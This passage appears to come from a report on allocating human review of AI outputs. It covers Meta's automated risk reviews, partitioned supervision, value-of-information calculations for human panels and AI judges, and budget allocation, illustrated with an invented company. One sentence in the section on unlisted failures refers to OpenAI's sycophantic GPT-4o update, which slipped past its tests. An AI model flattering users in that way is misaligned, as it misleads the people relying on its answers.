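Meta has faced a similar choice over its product risk reviews. Before launching a feature, the company assesses whether the feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misinformation. Human reviewers used to do almost all of these assessments, and product teams couldn't launch without the reviewers' approval.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, described Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of the reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks or those where the team wanted more feedback. Meta was also considering automating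 reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

A former Meta executive told NPR anonymously that launching more products faster and with less rigorous scrutiny meant higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room for some automation but objected to giving product teams so much control. Most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, he said, and Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. Some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

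Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and was auditing the ones that people didn't review. It gave Burleigh (2025) a similar account in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy*, without confirming or denying NPR's details. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in a conversation reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and issues that the rules don't cover go to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions.

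Both accounts could be accurate. People can write every rule even if nobody reviews a particular feature before it launches. It therefore matters who decides that the existing rules cover the feature. If that decision depends on the product team's answers to a questionnaire, the people with the strongest reason to launch have a lot of influence over whether an expert ever sees the feature. A team may also miss a risk in good faith, because it lacks the knowledge to assess it and doesn't realise this. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that assessing risk takes expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect.

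Meta has since reported in its *Privacy progress update* that it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month against hundreds of reusable requirements. If it automated 90% of those reviews, people would handle about 180 a month. Senior experts decide critical questions about new products that the requirements may not cover, and their decisions become new requirements. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

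Turning experts' decisions into rules is worth copying, because one careful judgment can then settle many later cases. But a rule written for one product may be applied to another that it doesn't fit. Protti reports that the program is catching risks earlier and applying safeguards more consistently, but gives no error rates from before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the automated reviews miss more than people did.

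A company that adopts this approach should have someone outside the product team decide whether a task is new and how serious its errors are. The team that built the refund tool at the invented company, for example, should not decide whether claims about subscriptions fall under the old policy for returned goods.

Meta's plans for content moderation are easy to confuse with these because they involve a similar figure. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta hoped to give AI more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

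### When no single expert can judge the answer

Some tasks need human judgment but are too broad for any one person to judge. Suppose the invented company asks its model to find the cause of outages, which could lie in billing, the app, the network or the database. No engineer knows all four systems well enough to say whether the model is right, but the database engineer can often rule out the database as the cause.

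*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such answers. For each case, the company picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the cause lies in that person's field. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. Among the cases that got a no, the company then counts how often the model's answer differed from the option the specialist ruled out.

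That share is higher than the model's accuracy, because a wrong answer can also avoid the excluded option. With K options, a wrong answer matches the excluded one with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of answers that avoid it, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If the model avoids the excluded system in 90% of outages, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A model with that accuracy is wrong in 30% of outages and would name the excluded system in a third of those, or 10% of the total.

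Ruling out one option conveys less than giving the right answer, so the company needs more labels. To match the precision of one full label, it needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

labels of this kind, where A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 for the outages, which could be a good bargain if an engineer can check one system in a few minutes and a full diagnosis takes a day. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the figure rises to 71.

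Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using those answers to simulate the specialists. On summaries of medical research sorted by type of disease, ordinary labels put accuracy at 70.4%, and ruled-out options put it at 68.8%. Combining the two reduced the uncertainty by about a quarter compared with ordinary labels alone. The method did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries. Even with 15 ruled-out options for every ordinary label, the estimate from ruled-out options had a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with seven for the estimate from ordinary labels.

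Exclusions also guided an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests, which suggests that such weak labels can help improve a model as well as measure it.

Real specialists would make mistakes that the simulated ones didn't, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of three points in the accuracy estimate with four options, and 15 points with 16. The company also has to keep choosing specialists at random, which will feel wasteful to anyone who has a hunch about the cause. If it always asked the engineer whose system looked most suspicious, the engineers would tend to rule out tempting wrong answers, and the formula would underestimate the model's accuracy.

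The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, each belonging to one specialist. The possible causes of an outage can be listed this way, but medication answers can't, because they may be wrong in ways that nobody thought to list.

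## Calculating what another human judgment is worth

Even after each task has a default source of labels, the company can buy extra human judgments for any task. It can use decision analysis, the study of choosing under uncertainty, to work out whether those judgments are worth the price.

### Perfect and sample information

Suppose the invented company has trained a new version of its medication model. It puts the chance that the new version is worse than the old one at 20%. After allowing for the errors that pharmacists would catch, releasing a worse version would lose $250,000 and releasing a better one would gain $100,000. Keeping the old version changes nothing. The average gain from releasing is

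0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $250,000 = $30,000,

so with nothing more to go on, the company should release.

If the company could find out for certain which version was better, it would release the new one only when that was right, and would gain 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000 on average. Finding out is therefore worth $50,000. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call this the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In symbols,

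EVPI = E[max_a u(a, θ)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)],

where u(a, θ) is the gain from action a if the truth is θ, max_a picks the best action, and E averages over everything that might be true. In the first term the company learns the truth and then acts. In the second it has to act first.

*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Howard imagines buying the answer from a clairvoyant. No real test can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so a test of the medication model is worth at most $50,000.

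Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a panel of pharmacists compares the two versions' answers, and its overall verdict is right 90% of the time, whichever version is better.

| Panel's verdict on the new version | How often | Chance that it is worse | Average result of releasing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 74% | 3% | Gain of $90,500 | Release |
| Worse | 26% | 69% | Loss of $142,000 | Keep the old version |

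With the panel, the company gains about $90,500 in 74% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $67,000 on average. That is $37,000 more than it would gain by releasing without asking. Raiffa and Schlaifer's name for this is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = E_z[max_a E(u(a, θ) | z)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)],

where z is the result of the test. Subtracting the cost of the test gives the net gain, which is $17,000 for a panel that costs $20,000. Subtracting the $37,000 from the $50,000 ceiling leaves $13,000, the most that any further test could add on average.

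### Answers that can't change the decision

Suppose the company also has a new version of its ticket-summary model, again with a 20% chance of being worse. Here a worse version would lose only $5,000 and a better one would gain $20,000, so releasing it would gain $15,000 on average. The company could hire a panel that is right 90% of the time for this model too. If the panel said the new version was worse, the chance that it really was worse would rise to 69%, but releasing it would still gain about $2,700 on average. The company would release the new version whatever the panel said, so the panel's judgment is worth nothing here.

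A human judgment has value only if its answer could change a decision. The company should keep the old medication model if the chance that the new one is worse exceeds 100 / 350, or about 29%. For ticket summaries, the threshold is 20 / 25, or 80%. If the panel judges the new model worse, that chance rises from 20% to 69%, which is enough to change the medication decision but not the ticket decision. A panel that was right more than 94% of the time could change the ticket decision too, but even perfect information about the ticket model is worth only $1,000.

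High uncertainty is also a poor reason to pay for an answer. In Howard's main example, scaled here to dollars, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its costs could be anything from zero to $96,000, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $192,000. The second range is only twice as wide, yet learning the lowest rival bid is worth $27,000 and learning its own costs is worth $1,000. If the company knows the lowest rival bid, it can choose whether to win and, if so, bid just below it. Knowing its own costs only helps it adjust its bid a little.

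Reviewers can make a similar mistake by prioritising the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value*, a 2026 paper, argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer could do anything about the error, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. In its benchmark, ranking outputs by review value did about as well as ranking by risk on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. It did better on another because it favoured the kinds of error that reviewers could fix under the benchmark's assumptions.

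Researchers have begun to test AI agents on the same skill. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives an agent an incomplete request and a person who knows the missing facts. The agent has to find the few facts that would change its plan. The benchmark also includes control cases in which the hidden fact would not change the plan.

Many evaluation teams instead choose a sample size to reach a target precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels that takes when AI labels are also available. A precision target is sensible for an error rate that many people will use for different purposes. For a single decision it can waste money, since the company could measure the ticket model's improvement to within one percentage point and then release the model, as it would have done anyway. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians said consequences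 mattered but treated conventional cut-offs, such as 5%, with "superstitious awe".

### Asking people after an AI verdict

The company also has an AI judge that compares versions of the medication model at almost no cost per verdict. It flags 70% of the versions that are worse and wrongly flags 20% of those that are better.

| | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 30% | 70% |
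| Chance that the new version is worse | 47% | 9% |
| Decision without the panel | Keep the old version | Release |
| Value of asking the panel as well | $36,000 | $10,000 |

The judge alone is worth $19,000 because it stops 30% of releases, which would have lost an average of about $63,000 each. The panel adds another $18,000, which is the average of the last row weighted by how often each verdict happens.

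The panel is worth much more after a flag than after a pass because it is more likely to change the decision. It disagrees with 53% of flags, and each time the company gains about $69,000 on average by releasing a version it would have held back. It disagrees with only 17% of passes, and each disagreement saves about $60,000. If the panel costs $20,000, the company should therefore ask it only after a flag.

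| Policy | Value of the information | Average cost of the panel | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | $19,000 | $0 | $19,000 |
| Panel only | $37,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| AI judge, then the panel every time | $37,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| AI judge, then the panel after a flag | $29,900 | $6,000 | $23,900 |

The second and third policies give identical results because the company always follows the panel when the panel and the AI judge disagree. In this example, the judge is useful only for showing when the company can skip the panel.

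The best policy depends on the panel's price. Below about $10,000 the company should always ask the panel, and above about $36,000 it should rely on the AI judge alone. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a more elaborate problem, where a company must determine whether the share of good outputs is at one level or another. The method chooses whether to send each output to an AI, to a person, or to an AI and then perhaps a person, and stops when it has enough evidence. After an AI verdict, a person adds only the information missing from that verdict, and some verdicts leave out much more than others.

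In simulations that varied the price of human review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving reached 39% when the required error rate was lower. It was largest at middling prices and shrank towards zero when human review was very cheap or very expensive. The method assumes that human labels are always right, but the company's panel sometimes makes mistakes.

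Developers often use a fixed rule instead, such as asking a person whenever the AI's confidence falls below 80%. Such a rule treats the medication and ticket models alike, although the same doubt should stop the release of the medication model but not the ticket model. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the expected gain from an answer to decide when an AI agent should interrupt its user with a question. On four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

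### When the panel and the judge make the same mistakes

The figures above assume that the panel's mistakes are independent of the judge's, given whether the new version is actually better or worse. That is optimistic, because a confidently written wrong dose may fool both. The panel could instead still be right 90% of the time, but wrong only when the judge is also wrong. A different problem arises if the panel sees the judge's verdict first and copies it half of the time.

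| Value of asking the panel | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes | Panel copies the judge half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a flag | $36,000 | $27,000 | $18,000 |
| After a pass | $10,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 |
| Average | $18,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 |

Shared mistakes make the panel less useful after a flag, because it now wrongly rejects half of the good versions that the judge flagged, compared with one in ten before. After a pass, the panel misses a third of the bad versions instead of a tenth, but it no longer raises false alarms about good ones. In this example, avoiding those false alarms saves more money than the extra misses lose, so the panel is more useful after a pass. The average stays at $18,000 because the panel is right as often as before and the company still follows it.

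Copying does more damage because it makes the panel less accurate. Even after a flag, the panel is then worth only $18,000, less than its $20,000 price. The company can prevent copying cheaply by hiding the judge's verdict from the panel. To detect shared mistakes, it has to count how often the panel and the judge were both wrong in past cases where it eventually learned the truth.

### Labels that improve a model

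So far the judgments have informed a single decision. A label that trains a model has value through all the decisions the model later makes. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, define that value as

(expected cost of the model's errors now) − (expected cost after training on the label) − (cost of the label).

Nobody knows the label beforehand, so the second term averages over the possible labels, weighting each by its probability under the model.

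They tried this on 207 voicemails that one person had received over eight months. The model had to learn, for example, whether the caller was close to the recipient. Labelling a message cost one cent per second of its length, and misclassifying one cost $10. If p is the model's probability that the caller is close, the expected cost of an unlabelled message under their formula is $20 × p × (1 − p), which is $5 when p is 50% and $4.80 when it is 40% or 60%. Suppose that labelling one 30-second message, at a cost of 30 cents, would move the model from 50% to either 40% or 60% on 100 other messages. The total expected cost of those 100 messages would fall by $20.

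In the experiment, the model started with one labelled message of each kind, and the researchers then added 20 labels chosen either by this calculation or at random.

| What the model had to detect | Accuracy, chosen by value | Accuracy, chosen at random | Total cost, chosen by value | Total cost, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller close to the recipient | 72.9% | 67.8% | $519 | $635 |
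| Call from a mobile phone | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632 | $728 |
| Urgent message | 53.2% | 53.2% | $900 | $913 |

The calculation saved about $100 on each of the first two tasks and no significant amount on the third, probably because the recordings contained too little information about urgency for any label to help. The data came from one person's voicemail and the researchers chose the $10 penalty themselves, so the exact savings mean little.

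The value of more human labels depends on how long a company will use the model trained on them. Suppose refund errors cost the company $40,000 a month, and 2,000 more labels at $1.50 each would reduce those errors by 5%. The labels would cost $3,000 and save $2,000 a month, so they are worth buying only if the company will use the model for more than a month and a half. To estimate the 5%, the company can train the model on half of its existing labels, then on all of them, and compare the error rates.

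One judgment can both settle a live case and improve the model. *Breaking Boundaries*, by Kapoor and Horvitz, describes a method for diagnosis that weighs both benefits. Each refund claim that the policy doesn't settle has an expected loss of $2.67. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a $1.50 check saves just $1.33 on average, but it is still worth making if the resulting label is worth 25 cents as training data, because the total benefit is then $1.58.

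### A second label or a new case

When labels are unreliable, the company may do better to have someone else judge a case it has already labelled than to pay for a label on a new one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how much a majority vote helps. If each person is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

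p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time if each person is right 70% of the time, and 97% of the time if each is right 90% of the time. At the earlier rough estimate of 82% accuracy for each of GDPval's experts, a group of three would be right 91% of the time.

Whether relabelling is the best use of the money depends on how much a new case would improve the model. Sheng and colleagues trained classifiers on standard datasets, including one of mushrooms labelled as edible or not, and made some of the labels wrong on purpose. With 100 mushrooms and labels that were right 60% of the time, more labels on the same mushrooms helped more than new mushrooms. With 50 mushrooms and labels that were right 80% of the time, new mushrooms helped more. Relabelling therefore suits a task with noisy labels and enough cases that adding more no longer improves the model much.

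Collecting several labels per case also suits tasks where new cases are expensive to obtain. If preparing a case costs three times as much as labelling it, a case with one label costs four units and a case with five labels costs eight. The extra labels raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, which nearly doubles the advantage over a coin toss. Buying five labels per case beat buying twice as many cases with one label each on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

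The company shouldn't relabel only the cases on which people disagreed. Sheng and colleagues found that a rule of that kind put most of the labels on a few contested cases and never returned to those where the first few people had all made the same mistake. A better rule combined uncertainty about the true label, given the number of votes on each side, with the trained model's uncertainty. When individual labels were 60% accurate, models trained using this rule averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 74% when every case was relabelled in turn.

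The mistakes in these experiments were independent, and every case was equally hard. Sheng and colleagues warn that real people's errors are likely to be correlated. If three pharmacists learned the same outdated dosing rule, they will all make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't correct it. A second label is therefore most useful when it comes from someone with different training.

If the company only wants to know the model's pass rate and new outputs are free, it should label new outputs instead of relabeling old ones. A second label on an old output reduces only the noise from reviewers, while a label on a new output also reduces the random error from which outputs were sampled.

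### Guessed probabilities

The 20% chance that the new medication model is worse is a guess, and Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that the value of a one-off test always depends critically on such guesses. The company can check how much this guess matters by recalculating the test's value with other percentages.

| Chance that the new version is worse | Value of perfect information | Value of the panel |
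|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $13,500 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $37,000 |
| 30% | $70,000 | $55,500 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $32,500 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $0 |

The panel is worth most when the chance that the new version is worse is near 29%, where the company is almost indifferent between releasing it and not. Without an AI judge, a $20,000 panel is worth hiring as long as that chance is between about 13% and 61%. It is much easier to judge whether the chance falls in that range than whether it is exactly 20%. If four of the company's last 20 new versions were worse, the true rate could easily be from 8% to 42%, and the panel is worth its price over most of that range. The panel's accuracy is also a guess. The panel would be worth $24,000 at 80% accuracy, but only $11,000 at 70%.

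Starting beliefs matter more when failures are rare. Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate what someone with each of three starting beliefs should conclude after a test finds no failures. For 200 medication answers with no failures, their formulas give estimated failure rates of about one in 200, one in 20,000 and one in a million. The test can't show which estimate is right, so the company would have to defend its starting belief on other grounds, such as the record of similar models.

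The dollar figures also assume that the company cares only about average gains and losses. A small company that would go bankrupt from a $250,000 loss might refuse to release without a panel's approval. It should then value the panel at the most it would pay for it, given its attitude to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the other common measure, the expected increase in utility, to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

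### Judgments that are useful only in groups

The panel's verdict might rest on 500 separate comparisons. Any one of them is very unlikely to change the release decision, so a company that valued them one at a time would judge each one worthless and collect none. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has this weakness and can stop buying labels when a larger set would still be worth the cost. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also uses the shortcut of valuing judgments one at a time. It values a question to a user by assuming that the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer.

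The ticket model shows how this can mislead. One panel is worth nothing, because a single bad verdict leaves the chance that the new version is worse at 69%, too low to change the company's decision. But if a second, independent panel agreed, the chance would rise to 95%, and the company would keep the old version. The two panels together are worth $650. If each cost $200 and the company hired the second only after a bad verdict from the first, it would spend about $250 on average, for a net gain of about $400.

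The opposite happens for the medication model, where the first panel is worth $37,000 and a second adds only $2,700. In Howard's bidding example, learning the company's costs and its rivals' bid together is worth $29,000, which is $1,000 more than the sum of their separate values. The remedy is to calculate the value of several batch sizes, such as 50, 200 and 500 judgments, and to include plans to buy a second batch only after certain results from the first.

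### Failures that nobody listed

Every calculation here starts from a list of what might be true, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's method requires the decision maker to give each possibility a probability. The list for the medication model had only two possibilities, that the new version was better or that it was worse. If the new version gave safer doses but sometimes revealed other patients' prescriptions, neither description would fit, and the calculation would assign no value to looking for the problem.

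OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, described earlier, had a gap of this kind. The company can add a line for "something else", but its probability and cost will be little more than guesses. A 2% chance of an unlisted failure costing $2 million would reduce the average gain from releasing by $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 that made releasing look worthwhile. People who read outputs without a checklist may find such a failure, even when the calculation doesn't justify paying them.

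## Dividing a labelling budget across tasks

A company that buys human judgments for several tasks from one budget must decide how many to buy for each. If it wants to measure how well its models perform on every task, a rule from survey statistics gives the best division. The rule requires three figures for each task, of which the residual variance is the hardest to get.

### The Neyman rule

The company wants to estimate the average score that people would give a task's outputs, and uses prediction-powered inference to combine human and AI labels. When AI labels are plentiful, the variance of that estimate is A/n, where n is the number of human labels and A is the residual variance. Let c be the cost of one human label on the task, and w the importance of an accurate estimate. The company wants to minimise the weighted error,

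sum of wA/n over all tasks,

while keeping the total cost, the sum of cn, within a budget B.

One more label reduces a task's wA/n by about wA/n². Dividing by the label's cost gives the reduction per dollar, wA/(cn²). If a dollar reduced the error more on refunds than on summaries, the company could do better by moving a dollar from summaries to refunds. At the best division, wA/(cn²) is therefore the same for every task, which makes n proportional to √(wA/c). Scaling the numbers to use up the budget gives

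n = B × √(wA/c) / (sum of √(wAc) over all tasks).

Because of the square root, a task with four times the residual variance of another gets only twice as many labels. A task whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many, so the company still spends twice as much on it.

*Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) credits Tschuprow (1923) and Neyman (1934) with the original rule for dividing one sample among groups within a population. Their rule makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) replaced the ordinary variance with the residual variance, the part that AI labels don't account for. If people's scores vary equally on two tasks, but AI labels account for three-quarters of the variation on one and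 none on the other, the second task should get twice as many human labels.

### Three tasks and $11,400

Suppose the invented company wants detailed quality scores from 0 to 1, in addition to its routine passes and fails. The scores take longer to produce, so each one costs more than the checks described earlier. The company has $11,400 to spend.

| Task | w | A | c | Labels | Spending | wA/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
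| Ticket summaries | 1 | 0.04 | $1 | 200 | $200 | 0.0002 |
| Refund decisions | 4 | 0.09 | $4 | 300 | $1,200 | 0.0012 |
| Medication questions | 100 | 0.04 | $25 | 400 | $10,000 | 0.0100 |

The weighted error is 0.0114, and spending one more dollar on any of the three tasks would reduce it by about a millionth. Two simpler rules give very different results.

| Rule | Summaries | Refunds | Medication | Weighted error |
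|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman rule | 200 | 300 | 400 | 0.0114 |
| Same number of labels for each task | 380 | 380 | 380 | 0.0116 |
| Same spending on each task | 3,800 | 950 | 152 | 0.0267 |

Buying the same number of labels for each task is nearly optimal here because medication labels are so expensive that they take up 83% of the budget, close to the 88% the Neyman rule gives them. Spending the same amount on each task more than doubles the error. The company would need about $26,700 to get the same accuracy that way, because a dollar spent on medication would reduce the error 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on summaries. A company should therefore compare its usual rule with the Neyman rule before deciding whether to change it.

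### Where the importance weights come from

The weights depend on what the company will do with the estimates. Suppose it uses each one to decide how many staff should check a task's outputs. If the estimate is exactly right, the company picks the best number. A slightly wrong estimate does little harm, because staffing levels close to the best one cost almost the same. A larger mistake does disproportionately more harm. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, express this with a standard approximation:

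loss ≈ ½ × (curvature of the loss) × (estimate − truth)²,

where the curvature measures how quickly the loss grows as the decision moves away from the best one. The weight w is proportional to that curvature.

Suppose an estimate that is off by one point in 100 costs the company $100 on summaries, $400 on refunds and $10,000 on medication, and an estimate twice as far off costs four times as much. These losses give the weights of 1, 4 and 100 in the table, and they make the weighted error of 0.0114 equal to an expected loss of $11,400. The last dollar spent on labels then reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the budget is the right size. Halving the budget would save $5,700 on labels but add $11,400 to the expected loss.

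The weight is different from the error cost. A task with a very high error cost still has zero weight if no decision depends on the estimate. The approximation also requires a loss that changes smoothly, so for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model, the company should use the value-of-information calculation instead.

A company that wants only one average score across all its outputs needs to weight each task by the square of its share of the outputs instead. With a million summaries, 50,000 refund decisions and 10,000 medication answers a month, the same budget would buy 9,500 labels on summaries, 356 on refunds and 19 on medication. The company would measure the overall average well but learn very little about medication, its most dangerous task.

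### Learning the residual variance while spending

The company can choose w and look up c, but it can't know A until people have labelled some outputs, because A depends on how strongly human and AI labels correlate. A also varies across tasks and models.

Ye and colleagues propose learning A during the labelling. Their method works as follows:

1. Buy a few labels on every task. Their experiments used three.
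2. Estimate each task's residual variance, Â, from its human and AI labels.
3. Add a bonus to Â that is larger for tasks with fewer labels, because their estimates are less reliable.
4. Buy the next label on the task with the highest w(Â + bonus)/(cn²).
5. Update that task's estimate and repeat from step 3 until the money runs out.

The score in step 4 is the reduction in error per dollar, calculated with A set towards the high end of its plausible range. Methods that choose this way are called upper-confidence-bound policies.

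The bonus prevents the policy from abandoning a task because its first few labels happen to agree. Suppose two tasks have equal importance and cost, and each has three labels. The first task's labels are identical, so its Â is zero. The second task's Â is 0.09. With the settings from Ye and colleagues' survey test, the scores are about 0.024 and 0.037, so the second task gets the next label. If its Â stays at 0.09, its score then falls to 0.016, and the first task gets the following label. Without the bonus, the first task's score would stay at zero and it would never get another label. In the survey test, a version with no bonus had about 4.7 times the squared error of equal allocation after 2,000 labels.

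Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between their policy's weighted error and the lowest possible one shrinks at least as fast as (ln B)/B² as the budget B grows. The error shrinks only as 1/B, so with a large enough budget the gap is a tiny fraction of the error. The proof applies to a version of the policy with a more conservative bonus than the one in the experiments.

### Results on simulated tasks

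The first test used 100 simulated tasks that were equal in importance and cost but differed in how much human labels varied and how well the AI predicted them. Ye and colleagues compared their policy with equal allocation and with an oracle given every task's true A. Both their policy and equal allocation used AI labels to correct the estimates.

With 2,000 labels, weighted error was 36.4% above the oracle's under equal allocation and 3.4% above it under the policy. The policy matched the accuracy that equal allocation reached with 1,000 to 2,000 labels while using 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels. Its squared error was about half that of the traditional approach, which divides labels equally and does not use AI.

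These savings depend on how much the tasks differ. When the researchers made the tasks much more alike, the policy's squared error was only 2.7% lower than equal allocation's, compared with 24.3% in the main test.

### Why the survey gains were smaller

The second test used real answers to 68 multiple-choice questions, each answered by between 651 and 2,058 people. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had predicted each person's answers from a profile of that person. The researchers simulated buying the human answers one at a time by drawing from the ones already collected, and repeated the simulation 500 times.

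The policy matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 2.5% fewer labels at a budget of 2,000, 4.0% fewer at 3,000 and 4.5% fewer at 4,000. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate.

The main reason for the small gain is that equal allocation was already close to the best division. When every task has the same importance and cost,

(error with equal allocation) / (lowest possible error) = (average of A) / (average of √A)².

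If half the tasks have an A of 0.04 and half have 0.09, this ratio is 1.04, so equal allocation is only 4% worse than the best division. In the survey, A varied tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239, but √A varied only about threefold, and most questions differed by less. Equal allocation was about 10% worse than the best division, and even the oracle saved only 7.7% to 9.3% of the labels.

The AI predictions added little to the differences between the questions. The model predicted the same answer for everybody on 21 questions, and on another five its predictions tended to move in the opposite direction from the human answers, so the best weight on the AI was zero for all 26. Allocating labels according to the variance of human answers alone would have raised the weighted error only 0.24% above the oracle's.

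The policy also lost some of the possible gain while it was learning. Twenty-five of the questions had only two answers. If most of the early respondents to such a question happened to agree, the policy underestimated A and moved to other questions while its estimate of the average was still wrong. Pass-or-fail labels could cause the same problem, especially when failures are rare.

Ye and colleagues remedied this by pulling each question's Â towards the average for all questions, as if the question had three extra labels of typical variability. With this change, the policy beat equal allocation by 1.5% at 1,000 labels, 4.0% at 2,000 and 5.3% at 4,000. A company with pass-or-fail labels should make the same adjustment and start with more than three labels per task.

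### Where adaptive allocation gains more

The survey had no real figures for importance or cost, so the main test gave every question the same importance and the same cost. Ye and colleagues then made up differences in these values to see when the policy would gain more. The table shows the policy's squared error relative to that of equal allocation, with a budget of 2,000.

| Change to the survey | The policy's error |
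|---|---|
| Questions differ in importance | 3.2% to 15.4% lower |
| Questions differ in cost | 1.8% to 8.0% lower |
| A varies about a hundredfold | 18.4% lower |
| Questions with high A are more important and cheaper to label | 39.8% lower |
| Questions with high A are less important and more expensive to label | 4.5% higher |
| Every question has the same A | 4.7% higher |

On simulated tasks, the error was about 60% lower when tasks with high A also had high importance and low cost. The policy isn't worth using in the cases in the last two rows, where equal allocation is already optimal or close to it, because it uses part of the budget to learn differences that don't matter.

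An AI company's tasks probably differ more than the survey questions did. The invented company's importance weights, for example, range from 1 to 100, and its costs per label from $1 to $25. Even so, giving each of its tasks the same number of labels came within 2% of the best division, because the most important task was also the most expensive to label. A company can estimate its own possible gain by putting rough figures for w, A and c into the Neyman rule before building anything more elaborate.

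### What the method leaves out

The method chooses labels that improve estimates of averages, and these can differ a lot from the labels that would be most useful for training a model. Once the company knows the average refund score precisely, another refund label has little value under this method, but it might still help the model learn to handle an unusual claim.

The method also assumes that each task's outputs come from the same population throughout. If the company updates its model halfway through the labelling, the earlier labels may be out of date and A may have changed. The policy still worked when Ye and colleagues changed the mix of respondents, but they did not test it with new populations, a new AI model or an AI laboratory's tasks.

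Tasks that get few labels need extra caution. In the survey test with 2,000 labels, about 4% of the question results used only 10 to 19 labels. For those, ranges that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so only 73% of the time. The same chance agreement that stopped the policy from requesting more labels also made the ranges too narrow. A minimum number of labels per task would help with both problems.

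### Pilot studies, past data and online learning

A company could estimate A in three ways. It could learn A online, as in the policy above. It could run a pilot study, labelling an equal number of outputs on each task to estimate A, and then fix the division of the remaining budget. Or it could predict A from past data.

Ye and colleagues compared pilots of different lengths with their own policy. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the oracle's, averaged over several budgets. The pilot's labels also counted towards the final estimates.

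| Method | Simulated tasks | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 35.2% | 10.1% |
| Pilot using 10% of the budget | 38.1% | 111.3% |
| Pilot using 20% | 26.3% | 47.8% |
| Pilot using 50% | 17.0% | 10.2% |
| Pilot using 70% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Pilot using 90% | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| Online learning | 9.5% | 6.9% |

A short pilot was worse than no pilot. On the survey, 10% of the budget left after the first three labels per task paid for only one to six extra labels per question, far too few to estimate a variance. A long pilot did as well as online learning on the survey but not on the simulated tasks, where it left too little money to act on the results. These figures come from the runs the researchers used to choose their settings, so they may slightly overstate how well both approaches work.

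In experiments with two groups, such as a treatment and a control, using a small pilot to apply the Neyman rule can give a less precise result than splitting people equally. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that this happens when outcomes vary by similar amounts in both groups, or when a few outcomes are extreme. If everyone in one group has the same outcome in the pilot, the rule assigns nobody else to that group (*When and How to Pilot*, 2026). For ticket summaries with a 4% failure rate, a pilot of 20 pass-or-fail labels has a 44% chance of finding no failures, and the rule would then give that task no more labels.

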